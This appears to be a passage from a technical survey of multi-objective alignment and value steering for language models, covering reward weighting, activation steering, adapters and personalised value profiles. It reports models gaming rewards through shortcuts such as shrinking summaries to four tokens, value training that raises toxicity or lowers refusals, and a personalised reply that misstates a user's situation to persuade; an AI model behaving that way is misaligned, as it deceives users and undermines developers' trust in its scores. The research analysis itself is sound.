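The experiments tested MAESTRO on chat and summarisation with up to three rewards. It had the best Pareto front on most tasks, and its advantage was largest for reward weights that a fixed distribution had covered poorly. Training took 8.95 hours of GPU time, less than half as much as any alternative and about a tenth as much as training a separate model for each set of weights.

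However, a low reward doesn't always mean that the model has had too little training on those weights. If useful jokes are hard to write, the adversary could keep choosing weights on which the model has little left to learn. Choosing weights by how far the model falls short of the best achievable reward would avoid this, but that best reward is usually unknown. Because MAESTRO uses a weighted sum, it also can't reach replies where the Pareto front curves inward.

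Letting users set weights suits some values better than others. In Lee and colleagues' example prompt, the user requests 80% harmlessness and then asks how to make a bomb. If the weights are ordinary text in the prompt, a user could just as easily request 0%. A developer would probably want to let users choose between security and self-direction in career advice but enforce a minimum for harmlessness separately.

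*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to predict the weights from the prompt, so the user doesn't choose them. The network is trained together with the dialogue model, which writes replies under the predicted weights and then learns from the highest-scoring ones. The network learns partly from reference weights calculated from the rewards of those replies. If a reply gets 2 for helpfulness and 1 for humour, the reference weights are 73% and 27% at the standard setting.

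Those reference weights describe what the reply did well, which may not be what the question needed. If the model gives an earnest answer to a request for a joke, the network learns to give helpfulness a high weight for such requests. Xu and colleagues use the reference weights only as weak guidance, and report better results than earlier methods on chat and summarisation. As in ArmoRM, two users who ask the same question get the same weights.

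### When one score rises and another falls

Training on a weighted total of several scores can make one of them worse, even when the weights are sensible. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* compares ten ways of combining rewards. In the main experiment, three small models were trained to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. In 19 of 30 runs, one objective fell well below its peak while another improved, and the one that fell was always accuracy.

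Models sometimes improved the other scores through shortcuts, such as writing much shorter outputs. In a summarisation test, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. They became more faithful to the article, since four tokens leave little room for errors, but covered less of it, with the coverage score falling from 0.241 to 0.054. In a programming test, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that worked fell from 56.5% to 42.4%.

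Accuracy can also fall because reinforcement learning is unstable, so the researchers trained a separate model on each objective. The model rewarded only for accuracy ended at 53.5% accuracy, compared with 35.9% for the model trained on all three rewards weighted equally. Its accuracy fell 5.9 points from its peak, compared with 14.1 points for the model trained on all three, so most of the fall came from combining the objectives.

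The paper explains how this can happen with a formula for a small training step of size η:

change in score m ≈ η × covariance(score m, total)

The covariance is positive if replies with a higher total also tend to score higher on m. In the resignation example, suppose the model is equally likely to send A (resign), B (a few mild remarks) or C (keep the job), with equal weights on self-direction and security. The totals are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. The covariance with the total is about 0.014 for security and −0.013 for self-direction, so training raises average security and lowers average self-direction. C's total is only 0.05 higher than the others, but with enough training the model will send C nearly every time, and average self-direction will fall from 0.08 to −0.7.

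The formula describes a single step and does not account for some of the worst failures. It matched the results of an instruction-following test, in which helpfulness had a negative covariance for about 42% of prompts and ended slightly lower than it started. But negative covariances were very rare in the mathematics and summarisation tests, even though accuracy and coverage fell sharply.

COVER, the paper's remedy, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance drops below a target. At the highest target tested, final accuracy in mathematics rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while the score for brevity fell from 0.959 to 0.859. At that setting, COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step until it made up 74% of the total weight, so a fixed higher weight might have had a similar effect. COVER didn't prevent the collapse in summarisation.

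Interference also depended heavily on the model. Eighteen of the 19 affected runs were on two Qwen2.5 models. On a newer Qwen3 model of similar size, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives, and only the plain weighted sum showed interference. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another, and needs to track each score separately during training.

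### Does the prompt limit which scores can rise together?

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this conflict to the training prompts. They argue that a prompt limits which scores can be high at the same time. For instance, if a user asks only for the quickest way to resign, few replies will score high on security. Mentioning two children and a mortgage makes both values relevant to the reply.

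To test this, they had a model write 16, 32 or 64 replies to each prompt. On prompts about safety, more than 30% of the replies got the lowest helpfulness score, and writing more replies didn't improve the distribution of scores. This is weak evidence of a limit if the percentages describe all the replies, because larger samples from the same model should contain about the same share of good ones. The best reply in a larger sample can still be better. For example, if 5% of replies are both safe and helpful, a sample of 16 has a 56% chance of including one, and a sample of 64 has a 96% chance.

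Their training results are more informative. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a dialogue model on pairs of replies to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. It doesn't need a separate reward model. When they trained on safety and helpfulness together, the model's replies beat a reference model's on helpfulness 53% to 54% of the time, whether the researchers had chosen the pairs from 16, 32 or 64 replies. Training on helpfulness alone raised that win rate to 68%, but only 30% of the model's replies to harmful requests were harmless.

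Their method, MORA, changes the prompts:

1. It finds prompts to which the model's replies score poorly on one quality, usually helpfulness.
2. A language model combines each one with a question that calls for the missing quality, and writes several versions.
3. The dialogue model answers each version many times. MORA keeps versions that produce both acceptable and unacceptable replies on the other qualities.
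4. It selects the version with the largest gap in the target score between the best acceptable reply and the worst unacceptable one, and uses those two replies as a training pair.

The table shows the results of training on both aims at once.

| Method | Harmless | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewarded soups, using DPO | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| Ordinary DPO on mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
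| MO-ODPO, which trains on varying weights | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MORA beats MO-ODPO by ten percentage points on helpfulness and 1.5 on harmlessness. The paper reports MORA's average as 86.67%, but its helpfulness and harmlessness scores average 87.8%, so the paper seems to understate the improvement.

These results show that better prompts can improve training, but they do not show that MORA overcame the conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness within individual replies. The researchers measured harmlessness on dangerous requests and helpfulness on a separate set of ordinary ones, so a model can do well on both by recognising which kind of request it has received. Training only on dangerous prompts may teach it to refuse too readily, while mixed prompts teach it to answer the acceptable part. But no reply can be both safe and fully helpful when a user asks only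 how to build a bomb.

### Rewarding the values that users express

The methods described so far reward a model for qualities of its reply. In *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025) instead reward it for the values that the user expresses afterwards. They wanted a system that helps distressed people reconnect with what matters to them, as some forms of psychotherapy do.

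The researchers did not simply reward positive emotion because polite thanks can score higher than real progress. An emotion classifier gave a perfunctory "Thank you" a positivity score of 0.758, but gave only 0.583 to a message in which the user accepted that change would be hard but committed to it.

They also analysed conversations in which crowdworkers sought emotional support from other crowdworkers, focusing on people who first rated their distress at 5, the maximum. Those whose distress fell to 1 or 2 expressed an average of 7.9 positive values in their last four messages, compared with 6.5 for those who ended at 3 or 4. This fits the idea that expressing values helps, but people may instead talk more about what they care about because they feel better.

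The system has three parts:

- **A target value detector** reads the conversation and predicts up to three values that the user could express next, from the 20 categories that Kiesel and colleagues defined.
- **A reference generator** drafts a reply that might encourage those values.
- **A supporter model**, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, considers the user's situation, decides whether to use the draft and writes the actual reply.

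Kim, Mok and colleagues trained the detector and the generator on more than 20,000 examples from a Reddit forum where people share personal troubles. When the original poster responded positively to a comment, the researchers treated the values in that response as good targets and the comment as a good way to encourage those values. They then trained the generator further on pairs made up of the successful comment and another reply to the same post.

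The supporter model first imitated simulated conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both roles. It then practised with a simulated user, writing one reply with the draft and one without it at each turn. The reward for a reply at turn t counts how often the target values appear in the user's next h messages:

reward = Nₜ₊₁ + γNₜ₊₂ + … + γ^(h−1)Nₜ₊ₕ

Here N is the count in each message, and γ makes later messages count for less. If γ is 0.5 and the target values appear twice in the next message and once in the one after, the reward is 2.5. The researchers used the two replies for DPO when their rewards differed by enough, which produced 3,301 training pairs.

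For the evaluation, the system talked to simulated users with 120 new personas. It did better than most of the alternatives on support skills and on reinforcing values, and it relieved distress about as well. Two clinical psychologists who co-wrote the paper praised how it acknowledged users' difficulties and pointed out positive aspects of their situations.

The evaluation has several weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini played the users in both training and testing and also rated the system's skills, so the supporter model may have learned what works on GPT-4o-mini. Human judges found the simulated users at least as natural as real ones, but that doesn't show that a person would respond to support in the same way. The researchers also left out conversations that hadn't finished within 20 turns, which could hide the system's worst failures. A conversation could count as finished when the user gave thanks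 and reached an emotion score of 0.6, a test that the perfunctory "Thank you" would pass but the more committed message would fail.

The reward also depends on the detector choosing suitable values. Suppose the user who is thinking of resigning sounds trapped, and Reddit commenters usually encourage such people to put their freedom first. The detector may then target self-direction, and the supporter model earns a reward when the user starts talking about independence. The model would earn the same reward if the user had cared more about security before the system changed their mind.

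## Steering a finished model as it replies

Training gives a model one balance of values, or a range of balances that its developer planned for. A developer can also steer the model while it answers, without retraining it, which makes it easier to suit each reply to a particular user or question. The table lists five ways to do this, starting with the one that interferes least with the model.

| Method | What it changes | Role of the value scores |
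|---|---|---|
| Choosing among drafts | Nothing inside the model | Rank the drafts |
| Prompts that name values | The text the model reads | Compare prompts, or help choose which values to name |
| Scoring the next word | The probability of each token | Raise or lower the probabilities |
| Activation steering | The model's internal activity | Select the examples that define each direction |
| Adapters | A small set of extra weights | Select the training examples |

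### Choosing among drafts

The simplest method is to have the model write several drafts and choose one by score, as in Sparrow and the text-adventure system by Qiu and colleagues. This works even if the developer can't see inside the model, and changing the weight given to each value takes no training. But the system can only send one of the model's drafts, and they may all be wrong for the user.

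A system can also choose between possible continuations partway through a reply. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), the model writes several continuations, each stopping at the end of a sentence or paragraph. Reward models for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness score them, and the system keeps the best one before going on. This improved whichever quality the researchers targeted. However, the reward models have to score unfinished replies, and a reply that opens by praising independence may go on to recommend keeping the job.

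### Comparing prompts with a value detector

A prompt can ask for a value by name. The dialogue model doesn't need a scorer to follow such a prompt, but a developer needs some way to find out which prompt works best. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) used a classifier trained on ValueNet to do this in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*.

They had Wizard-Vicuna-13B, a language model without the usual safety training, continue 1,000 everyday dialogues. One prompt asked for a short response, and the other asked for a short response that aligned with a named Schwartz value. The classifier checked whether the value was present before and after the model's reply, and each prompt received a score:

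score = times gained + times kept − times lost − 0.5 × times absent throughout

The table shows the counts for self-direction.

| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt naming self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gained | 175 | 550 |
| Kept | 192 | 292 |
| Lost | 118 | 18 |
| Absent throughout | 515 | 140 |
| Score | −8.5 | 754 |
| Score rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

Scores here can range from −655 to 1,000, so −8.5 rescales to 646.5 / 1,655, or 0.39. Naming the value raised the average rescaled score across the ten values from 0.57 to 0.83. Scores rose for every value, with the smallest gain for conformity (0.10) and the largest for self-direction (0.46).

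These results depend on a fairly unreliable classifier. Its average F1 on ValueNet's test scenarios was 0.66, and it was right only 52% of the time on self-direction and 51% on security. The classifier may also react to particular words, because ValueNet's scenarios came from a keyword search. A prompt that names a value makes such words more likely to appear in the reply, so a reply that mentions freedom while advising the user to stay put could count as a success.

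The score also does not distinguish neutral replies from opposing ones. If the developer is aiming for security, advice to resign counts the same as a remark about the weather. Abbo and Belpaeme suggest that automatic methods could use the score to search for better prompts. Such a search would also favour prompts that exploit the classifier's mistakes, so people would need to check the prompts it selects.

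### How far prompts can move different models

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim and colleagues tested prompts on a much larger scale. They steered ten models from 2024 and 2025 on 32 values: twelve from Schwartz's theory, six moral foundations, seven duties and seven groups of rights. The models answered 500 questions, and a judge placed each answer on a scale from −10 to 10 by ranking it among texts with known scores.

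One kind of prompt described a person who strongly valued, slightly valued, slightly rejected or strongly rejected something. The other gave the model three short texts from the matching part of this scale, presented as ones a user had written or agreed with. The researchers then measured how much each answer differed from the model's usual one.

They sorted the models into three groups:

- **Weakly steerable:** Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.
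- **Moderately steerable:** Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss and Mistral 3.1.
- **Strongly steerable:** Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.

The order was the same with both kinds of prompt, although the sample texts produced less extreme answers than the descriptions. Gemma 3 was also the judge, so its place in the top group is a little less certain.

The groups differed mainly in how they responded to negative targets. The weakly steerable models gave answers close to their usual ones even when the prompt described someone who strongly rejected benevolence or universalism. Answers from the strongly steerable models shifted a lot for both positive and negative targets.

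Models could resist steering for different reasons. One prompt described a person who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them, then asked whether to give money to charity or keep it for a long-awaited luxury. Claude declined to play the part. Phi-4 suggested splitting the money. Gemini kept all of it and said that if others couldn't fend for themselves, that was their own problem. Across the models, refusals became more common as the targets became more negative. A low steerability score can therefore reflect a safety measure that a developer may well want to keep.

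A model that resists these prompts may still follow a user's priorities. In a Schwartz profile, a low score for benevolence means a person considers other values more important. Very few such people would say they reject their friends' well-being. "Give less weight to benevolence" is a milder request than the negative prompts in this study, and models may follow it more readily.

The effect of steering also varied by value. Conformity hardly moved in either direction, while hedonism and most of the rights could be raised but were hard to lower. Security already scored high without steering, so it moved mostly downwards.

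Some of this resistance depended on the wording. In a separate test, models that were directly asked to reject conformity still scored 4.7 on average, which indicates support for the value. When they were asked to reject its two parts, following rules and not upsetting other people, the average fell to −1.7. For benevolence, the two kinds of request gave similar results.

Prompts moved the answers towards the target value about as much on barely related questions as on closely related ones. The models usually brought the value in anyway. This could annoy users of a real assistant, since someone who cares about security probably doesn't want to hear about it when asking for a poem. A system that steers towards a user's values also has to decide when they are relevant.

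### Asking for several values at once

Kim and colleagues also put two or five values in the same prompt. When they asked for a lot of one value and a little of a similar one, both rose in about that proportion, and swapping the amounts reversed the balance.

Opposed values interfered with each other. For example, when a prompt asked models to reject both conformity and hedonism, one fell sharply while the other fell much less or even rose slightly.

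When the prompt set targets for five values, it asked the model to express one strongly and two slightly, and to reject one slightly and one strongly. The strongly requested value dominated the answers. Asking the model to reject a value usually weakened that value without reversing it, and asking for a closely related value could cancel much of this effect. For example, benevolence ended up near neutral when the prompt strongly rejected it but strongly favoured universalism. Asking for a little of a value could also fail. Conformity sometimes fell when the prompt asked for a little of it and a lot of universalism.

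One of these prompts described a person who strongly valued pleasure, slightly valued success and control, slightly rejected independence and strongly rejected excitement. All six models whose answers appear in the paper kept the luxury and gave nothing to charity. Pleasure was the most relevant of the five values to that question, so the example may exaggerate how much it dominated. But the overall pattern suggests that when a prompt gives a detailed value profile, the answers will often reflect little more than the top value.

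### Adding scores to next-word probabilities

A developer who can see the model's probabilities can change them before the system picks each token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* gives the usual rule:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(w × r)

Here r is the reward for the reply so far, including the candidate token, and w is the steering strength. The system rescales the results so they add up to 1.

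Suppose the model has a 60% probability of advising the user to "resign" and a 40% probability of advising them to "stay". A security scorer gives "resign" −0.8 and "stay" 0.9. Steering multiplies each probability by exp(w × score), where w is the steering strength, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If w is 1, the products are 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 and 0.4 × 2.46 = 0.98, so the probability of "stay" rises to 78%. If w is 3, it rises to 99%.

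*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a version in which each objective has its own reward model and the user sets the weights. These reward models score the reply at every token, so they suit the task better than scorers trained only on complete replies.

The simplest way to combine values is to replace w × r with a weighted sum of their scores. This brings back the limits of weighted sums. If "resign" scores 0.9 on self-direction and "stay" scores −0.7, equal weights of one half give totals of 0.05 for "resign" and 0.10 for "stay". The probability of "stay" then rises only from 40% to 41%, because the two values almost cancel out. Scoring candidate tokens throughout a reply can also be much slower than choosing once among finished drafts.

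### Activation steering

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for each token. Activation steering adds another list, called a direction, to these numbers:

new activity = original activity + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the steering. To find a direction for security, researchers usually record the model's activity on replies that express security and on replies that don't, then subtract one average from the other. A learned scorer can select those replies. If it also scores general caution as security, the direction will reflect both.

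Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, found a similar problem with 21 values that an organisation might want its assistant to follow, such as integrity, confidentiality and innovation. They first derived a direction for each value by comparing replies that followed all the values relevant to a workplace scenario with replies that violated them. The directions were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94. The same pair of replies often served as an example for several values, so the directions mostly captured general compliance.

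Their remedy changes one value at a time:

1. The model answers a scenario with a prompt that lists all the relevant values.
2. It answers again with a prompt that leaves one value out.
3. A judge keeps the pair only if the first reply follows that value and the second doesn't, and if both replies follow at least half of the other values.
4. The average difference in activity between the two replies becomes the value's direction.

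For each model, between 384 and 803 of roughly 2,965 pairs passed the check. The similarities between the resulting directions were much lower, ranging from 0.09 to 0.45 in absolute value. The table shows how often a model judge found that replies followed every relevant value.

| Model | No steering | Prompt listing the values | Directions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8% | 67.4% | 62.4% | 69.6% |
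| Mistral-7B | 63.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 75.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.6% | 60.5% | 66.2% | 72.6% |

Adding the directions to the prompt helped all three models, while the earlier, nearly identical directions added little or made results worse. These figures come from averaging the examples for all 21 values into one direction and using it for every scenario. When Mittal and colleagues combined only the directions for the values relevant to each scenario, compliance was lower on two of the three models than with a comparable combination of all the values. The gains therefore seem to come from a better general push towards compliance rather than from controlling each value separately.

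*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether directions for different values have the relationships that Schwartz's circle predicts. It used about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expressed a value and one neutral answer. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the directions from the best method had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the circle. This fell to 0.33 on the version trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what people use in a chatbot.

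Other methods find a direction by adjusting it until the model gives the wanted answers. These directions steered about as well, but their correlations with the circle were close to zero, so a direction can produce the right answers without representing a value the way the theory describes. The researchers also subtracted the average of all the directions before the comparison. That average is a shared component like the one that dominated Mittal and colleagues' first attempt, and it is still present when a developer adds an ordinary direction to a model.

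Activation steering worked less well than prompts in VALUEFLOW. Kim and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B along directions for Schwartz's values at strengths from −10 to 10, and even the largest changes were limited. They also trained a small network to feed value information into the model without a written prompt, but its effects were weak too.

### ORBIT and interference between directions

In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) try to solve the further problems that adding several directions creates. They studied conversational tones, such as concise and empathetic, and personality traits, such as humorous and deceptive.

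Some of the directions partly opposed each other. "Concise" and "expert", for example, had a cosine similarity of −0.45 in one layer of a Llama model. If a developer adds the two at equal strength, each cancels 45% of the other's push.

The directions also had different lengths. In one layer, the longest trait direction was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If "expert" were 2.8 times as long as "concise", the net push towards "concise" would be 1 − 2.8 × 0.45, or −0.26. Adding the two directions would then make the model less concise, even though the developer had asked for it to be more concise. Rescaling the directions evens out their lengths but doesn't stop them from opposing each other.

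ORBIT replaces the sum with a single rotation:

1. It finds two directions for each attribute and combines them all into one shared space.
2. For each token, it measures whether the model's activity points towards or away from each attribute. An attribute that the activity already favours gets a weight of zero. The others get larger weights the further the activity points away from them.
3. It adds up the weighted attribute directions to find a target.
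4. It turns the part of the activity inside the shared space to face the target, without changing its length, and leaves the rest alone.

Suppose two attributes are at right angles and the activity measures −3 on the first and −1 on the second. The weights are 3 and 1, so the target points three times as far along the first attribute as along the second. Rotating the activity to the target changes its measurements to 3 and 1, which improves both attributes and keeps the total length at √10. An optional last step adds a small push, because rotation alone has little effect when the activity contains only a weak signal for an attribute.

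Ghasemi and colleagues tested three models with up to three attributes at a time and had GPT-4o mini score the replies from 0 to 10. ORBIT beat simple addition in 16 of 18 comparisons. With three traits on Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 1.86 without steering, 2.21 with addition and 3.83 with ORBIT. Both methods made the replies slightly less coherent. On the same model, ORBIT also beat addition when the researchers asked for four or five tones together.

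ORBIT's advantage was smaller for tones, and the only two comparisons it lost both involved three tones. According to one of the paper's tables, fewer than half of the targeted tones improved in those three-tone tests. ORBIT needs no training when the attributes change, but the researchers tuned the size of the optional push for each combination of attributes.

They didn't test Schwartz's values. ORBIT might stop the directions for security and self-direction from cancelling each other out inside a model, but this wouldn't make resigning to start a business any safer. At best, it could make the model more likely to suggest something that serves both values, such as keeping the job and building the business at weekends.

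### Adapters and personal value profiles

An adapter changes the model's weights without overwriting them. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, to a large weight matrix W:

new weights = W + s × BA

Here s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 adds about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. A developer can train one adapter for each human value, keep the main model fixed and switch on the adapters needed for each reply.

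In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) compared adapters with activation steering and prompts. The value profiles came from 959 Americans in a nationally representative sample, who had completed the 57-item questionnaire for Schwartz's nineteen values. For testing, they chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, eight for each value.

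They also used language models to write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict, with a short answer favouring each side. Other models labelled the values in each answer. The labelled answers provided about 137 training pairs per value for both the steering directions and the adapters. Each adapter learned through DPO to prefer answers that expressed its value.

When a request arrives, a language model rates each value's relevance to it as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then calculates

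priority = importance to the user × relevance to the request

and selects the two values with the highest priority. Importance is measured relative to the user's own average, so it can be negative. For the resignation example, suppose a user's scores are 1.2 for security, 0.5 for self-direction and 1.5 for protecting nature. If the first two have a relevance of 1 and nature has a relevance of 0, the system selects security and self-direction.

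If every relevant value is less important to the user than average, the formula gives them all negative priorities. Irrelevant values have a priority of 0, so they rank above the relevant ones. A system should therefore exclude irrelevant values before ranking the rest.

The prompt lists the two selected values and up to two relevant values that matter less to the user, with an instruction to prioritize the selected values over the others. In some conditions, the system also adds the selected values' steering directions or switches on their adapters.

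In the main tests, the researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on 132 requests they had set aside. GPT-4o mini rated how strongly each reply expressed the relevant values, and the researchers compared the order of these ratings with the order in the user's profile. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well its reasoning supported its advice.

| Method | Rank correlation with the user's values | Judged logic |
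|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 3.995 |
| User's age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.953 |
| Prompt with full profile | 0.292 | 3.637 |
| Prompt with selected values | 0.372 | 3.811 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Activation steering and selected values | 0.478 | 3.163 |
| Adapters | 0.377 | 3.699 |
| Adapters and selected values | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic details were almost useless. Selecting a few values worked better than supplying the whole profile, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute to focusing the model on what matters for the request. But when they removed the less important values from the prompt, the correlation in that test fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile. The prompt therefore needed to identify the less important values as well as the two important ones.

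Adapters with selected values gave the closest match, but the judge's logic score fell by almost 0.6 points. The fall was smaller in a study with 52 participants, whose average logic ratings were 4.10 for replies without personalisation, 4.04 for those with the selected-value prompt and 3.88 for those that also used adapters. Participants agreed only weakly with one another, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but their averages put the three methods in the same order as the judge did.

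A second study checked whether people noticed the values. Its 51 participants rated how much replies emphasised particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6. The selected-value prompt raised the ratings of the two target values from 4.44 to 4.62, a difference of 0.19 before rounding. Ratings of other values hardly changed.

This rise is small compared with the increase in rank correlation from 0.131 to 0.372. Both results can hold because a slight change in emphasis can reorder values that were almost level. But readers may barely notice an improvement that looks large in the table. The study of values also tested only the prompt, so nobody has checked with human raters whether the adapters' higher correlation of 0.522 reflects a difference people can see.

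The benefits varied between users. With adapters and selected values, the correlation was 0.61 for people who cared most about nature but 0.41 for those who cared most about dominance. Values concerned with personal gain were generally the hardest to express, probably because the model's earlier training favoured cautious and considerate advice. Kim and colleagues' models were similarly hard to steer away from benevolence.

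Adapters improved scores less on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. The selected-value prompt alone scored 0.541, and adding adapters raised this only to 0.593. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the selected-value prompt also scored higher than the full profile, at 0.354 compared with 0.214. Developers of more capable models may therefore get most of the benefit from a good prompt, without changing anything inside the model.

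One example shows how personalisation can harm a reply's reasoning. A user has won a six-month residency to make a series about street vendors, but helps older neighbours get their medication and feeds a sister's newborn twins in the evenings. The user says others could take over, but that it would be a scramble and could cause some harm. The model normally recommends staying at home, but recommends the residency when given a profile that favours achievement and self-direction. With the selected-value prompt, the model wrote that "it seems that there are arrangements in place" for the neighbours, which contradicts the user's account and makes the residency look like an easier choice than it was.

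### Consent and persuasion

A value profile is sensitive personal information. Participants in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's research filled in a questionnaire and consented to its use, on terms that prevent the researchers from publishing the raw profiles. A company could instead infer a profile from somebody's conversations without asking. The researchers argue that both approaches should require informed consent that users can later withdraw.

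Users could withdraw consent fairly easily with their method. They trained the directions and adapters on invented requests for advice, so the only part specific to a user is a list of nineteen numbers, which a company could delete without retraining the model. Removing a user's data would be much harder if the company had trained an adapter on that user's conversations.

Consent to store a profile doesn't settle how a company may use it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice matched to a person's values is likely to be more persuasive, which someone could exploit to influence that person. A bank could present the same loan to one customer as a route to independence and to another as protection for their family. The study didn't measure persuasion, so the size of this risk is unknown. But Rahman and colleagues found that chatbots could briefly shift people's priorities even without instructions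 to recommend anything.

The researchers don't think changing the steering method can remove this risk, because the ability to persuade comes from the personalisation itself. They recommend safeguards such as telling users when a reply has been matched to their values. Their own prompts, however, told the model not to name the values in its reply. That may have made the ratings fairer, but in a real product it would hide the tailoring from the user.

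A more open system could show which values it had used and let the user change them. It could also show the advice it would give someone with different priorities. In the residency example, the user could then compare the case for leaving with the case for staying, including the harm to the neighbours that the personalised reply played down.

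## Side effects on other values and fading over a conversation

Most tests of steering check whether a single reply expresses the target value more strongly, but not whether other values also changed or whether the effect lasts beyond the first few messages. Suppose a developer steers an assistant towards the value of security, and it advises a user to keep their job. The same steering could also make the assistant more deferential to authority, or its effect could wear off by the fifth reply.

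### What else changes when a model learns one value

To measure these side effects, Liu and colleagues trained four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families on one value at a time. They did this for 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, once with DPO and once by having the model imitate suitable replies. They then scored each trained model from 0 to 1 on how well it followed each of 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. If a model's score on a value was a before training on another value and a′ afterwards, the spillover is

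(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose, or (a′ − a) / a if it fell

A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so the spillover is 0.25. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 gives −0.25.

The correlation of 0.45 between these spillovers and similarity in the models' internal activity leaves most of the variation unexplained. A measure that treats the effect of value A on B as equal to the effect of B on A could have reached a correlation of about 0.89. The scenarios also build in some trade-offs, because following one value usually means going against the other. A negative spillover may mean only that the model now puts something else first, and it could still follow the value when nothing conflicts with it.

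*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) examines how such training changes a model's writing. The researchers trained eight open models, with 8 to 13 billion parameters, on 15 values, including empathy, honesty, creativity, deception and violence. A language model listed the values in replies from four existing preference datasets. The researchers kept the pairs in which only one reply expressed the target value, and training always favoured that reply. The models then wrote on 212 political issues, in some conditions with a prompt that named the value.

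Related values often appeared alongside the target value, as innovation did with creativity, transparency with honesty, and fairness with justice. On a separate test of human-like behaviour, steering towards any of the 15 values made the models more validating and more likely to express empathy. If Schwartz's values have the same effect, an assistant steered towards security could be more likely to tell users that their plans make sense, including a plan to resign.

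The values themselves may not fully explain the increase in validation. In just over half of the training pairs, the reply with the target value was the one that had originally lost the comparison, so the models were also learning to prefer replies that raters had liked less. In the models that already followed instructions, the prompt accounted for most of the increase in how often the target value appeared. For the instruction-following version of OLMo 2, it appeared in 2.7% of replies without steering, 3.9% after training alone, 53.8% with the prompt alone and 56.4% with both. The researchers measured validation in models that had both the training and the prompt, so the increase in validation may come mainly from telling a model to display a value.

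### Effects on safety

Arora and colleagues also gave the models 500 harmful instructions. Refusals became more common with values such as empathy, honesty, legality and privacy, and less common with deception and violence. Refusals fell most with creativity, which few developers would think of as a risk.

In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a separate Llama 2 7B model on each of 154 profiles of Schwartz's values. Fourteen profiles were extreme, with one value or one group of neighbouring values rated 6 and everything else rated 1. The other 140 came from European Social Survey respondents whose answers were closest to those extremes. Each model learned to write arguments that fitted its profile and to predict how strongly someone with that profile would agree with statements about values. The table shows how often the models produced toxic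 text when completing 3,000 provocative sentence openings.

| Model | Toxic completions |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 without further training | 17.0% |
| Trained to follow instructions (two datasets) | 4.9% and 5.9% |
| Trained to correct grammar | 5.2% |
| Trained to summarise dialogues | 17.6% |
| Given a value profile in the prompt | 17.7% |
| Trained on a value profile (average of 154) | 30.9% |

The training arguments weren't toxic themselves, since an automatic classifier gave only 5 of more than 8,000 a toxicity score above 50%. Putting a profile in the prompt hardly changed the rate, which suggests that the training method mattered at least as much as the values. Learning to argue about controversial issues may make a model more combative whatever profile it has. Training the same model on the same arguments with a flat profile would have helped separate the two explanations.

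Choi and colleagues related the strength of each value to 25 categories of harmful request. Hedonism was associated with more harmful replies about sexual content and physical harm, and power with more hate speech but less deception and physical violence. They explain these patterns with research on people, such as studies linking hedonism to delinquency. But ten values and 25 categories make 250 possible links, so about a dozen would pass the usual significance test by chance, and a psychological explanation is easy to find after seeing a link. Universalism, the concern for everyone's welfare, was associated with more harmful replies about deception and political campaigning. These are two of the strongest links, and they are hard to explain psychologically.

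Telling a model to ignore the linked value made it safer. On requests involving deception, the average harmfulness score of models trained on universalism-heavy profiles fell from 3.43 to 2.69 when the prompt told them to ignore universalism, and to 2.91 when it told them to be safe. The researchers didn't try telling the models to ignore an unrelated value, which might also have made them more cautious. Even without either prompt, these models scored slightly lower than Llama 2 without value training, which scored 3.51. The claim that value training makes models less safe therefore holds for toxic completions but not for these direct requests.

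### Which side effects Schwartz's circle predicts

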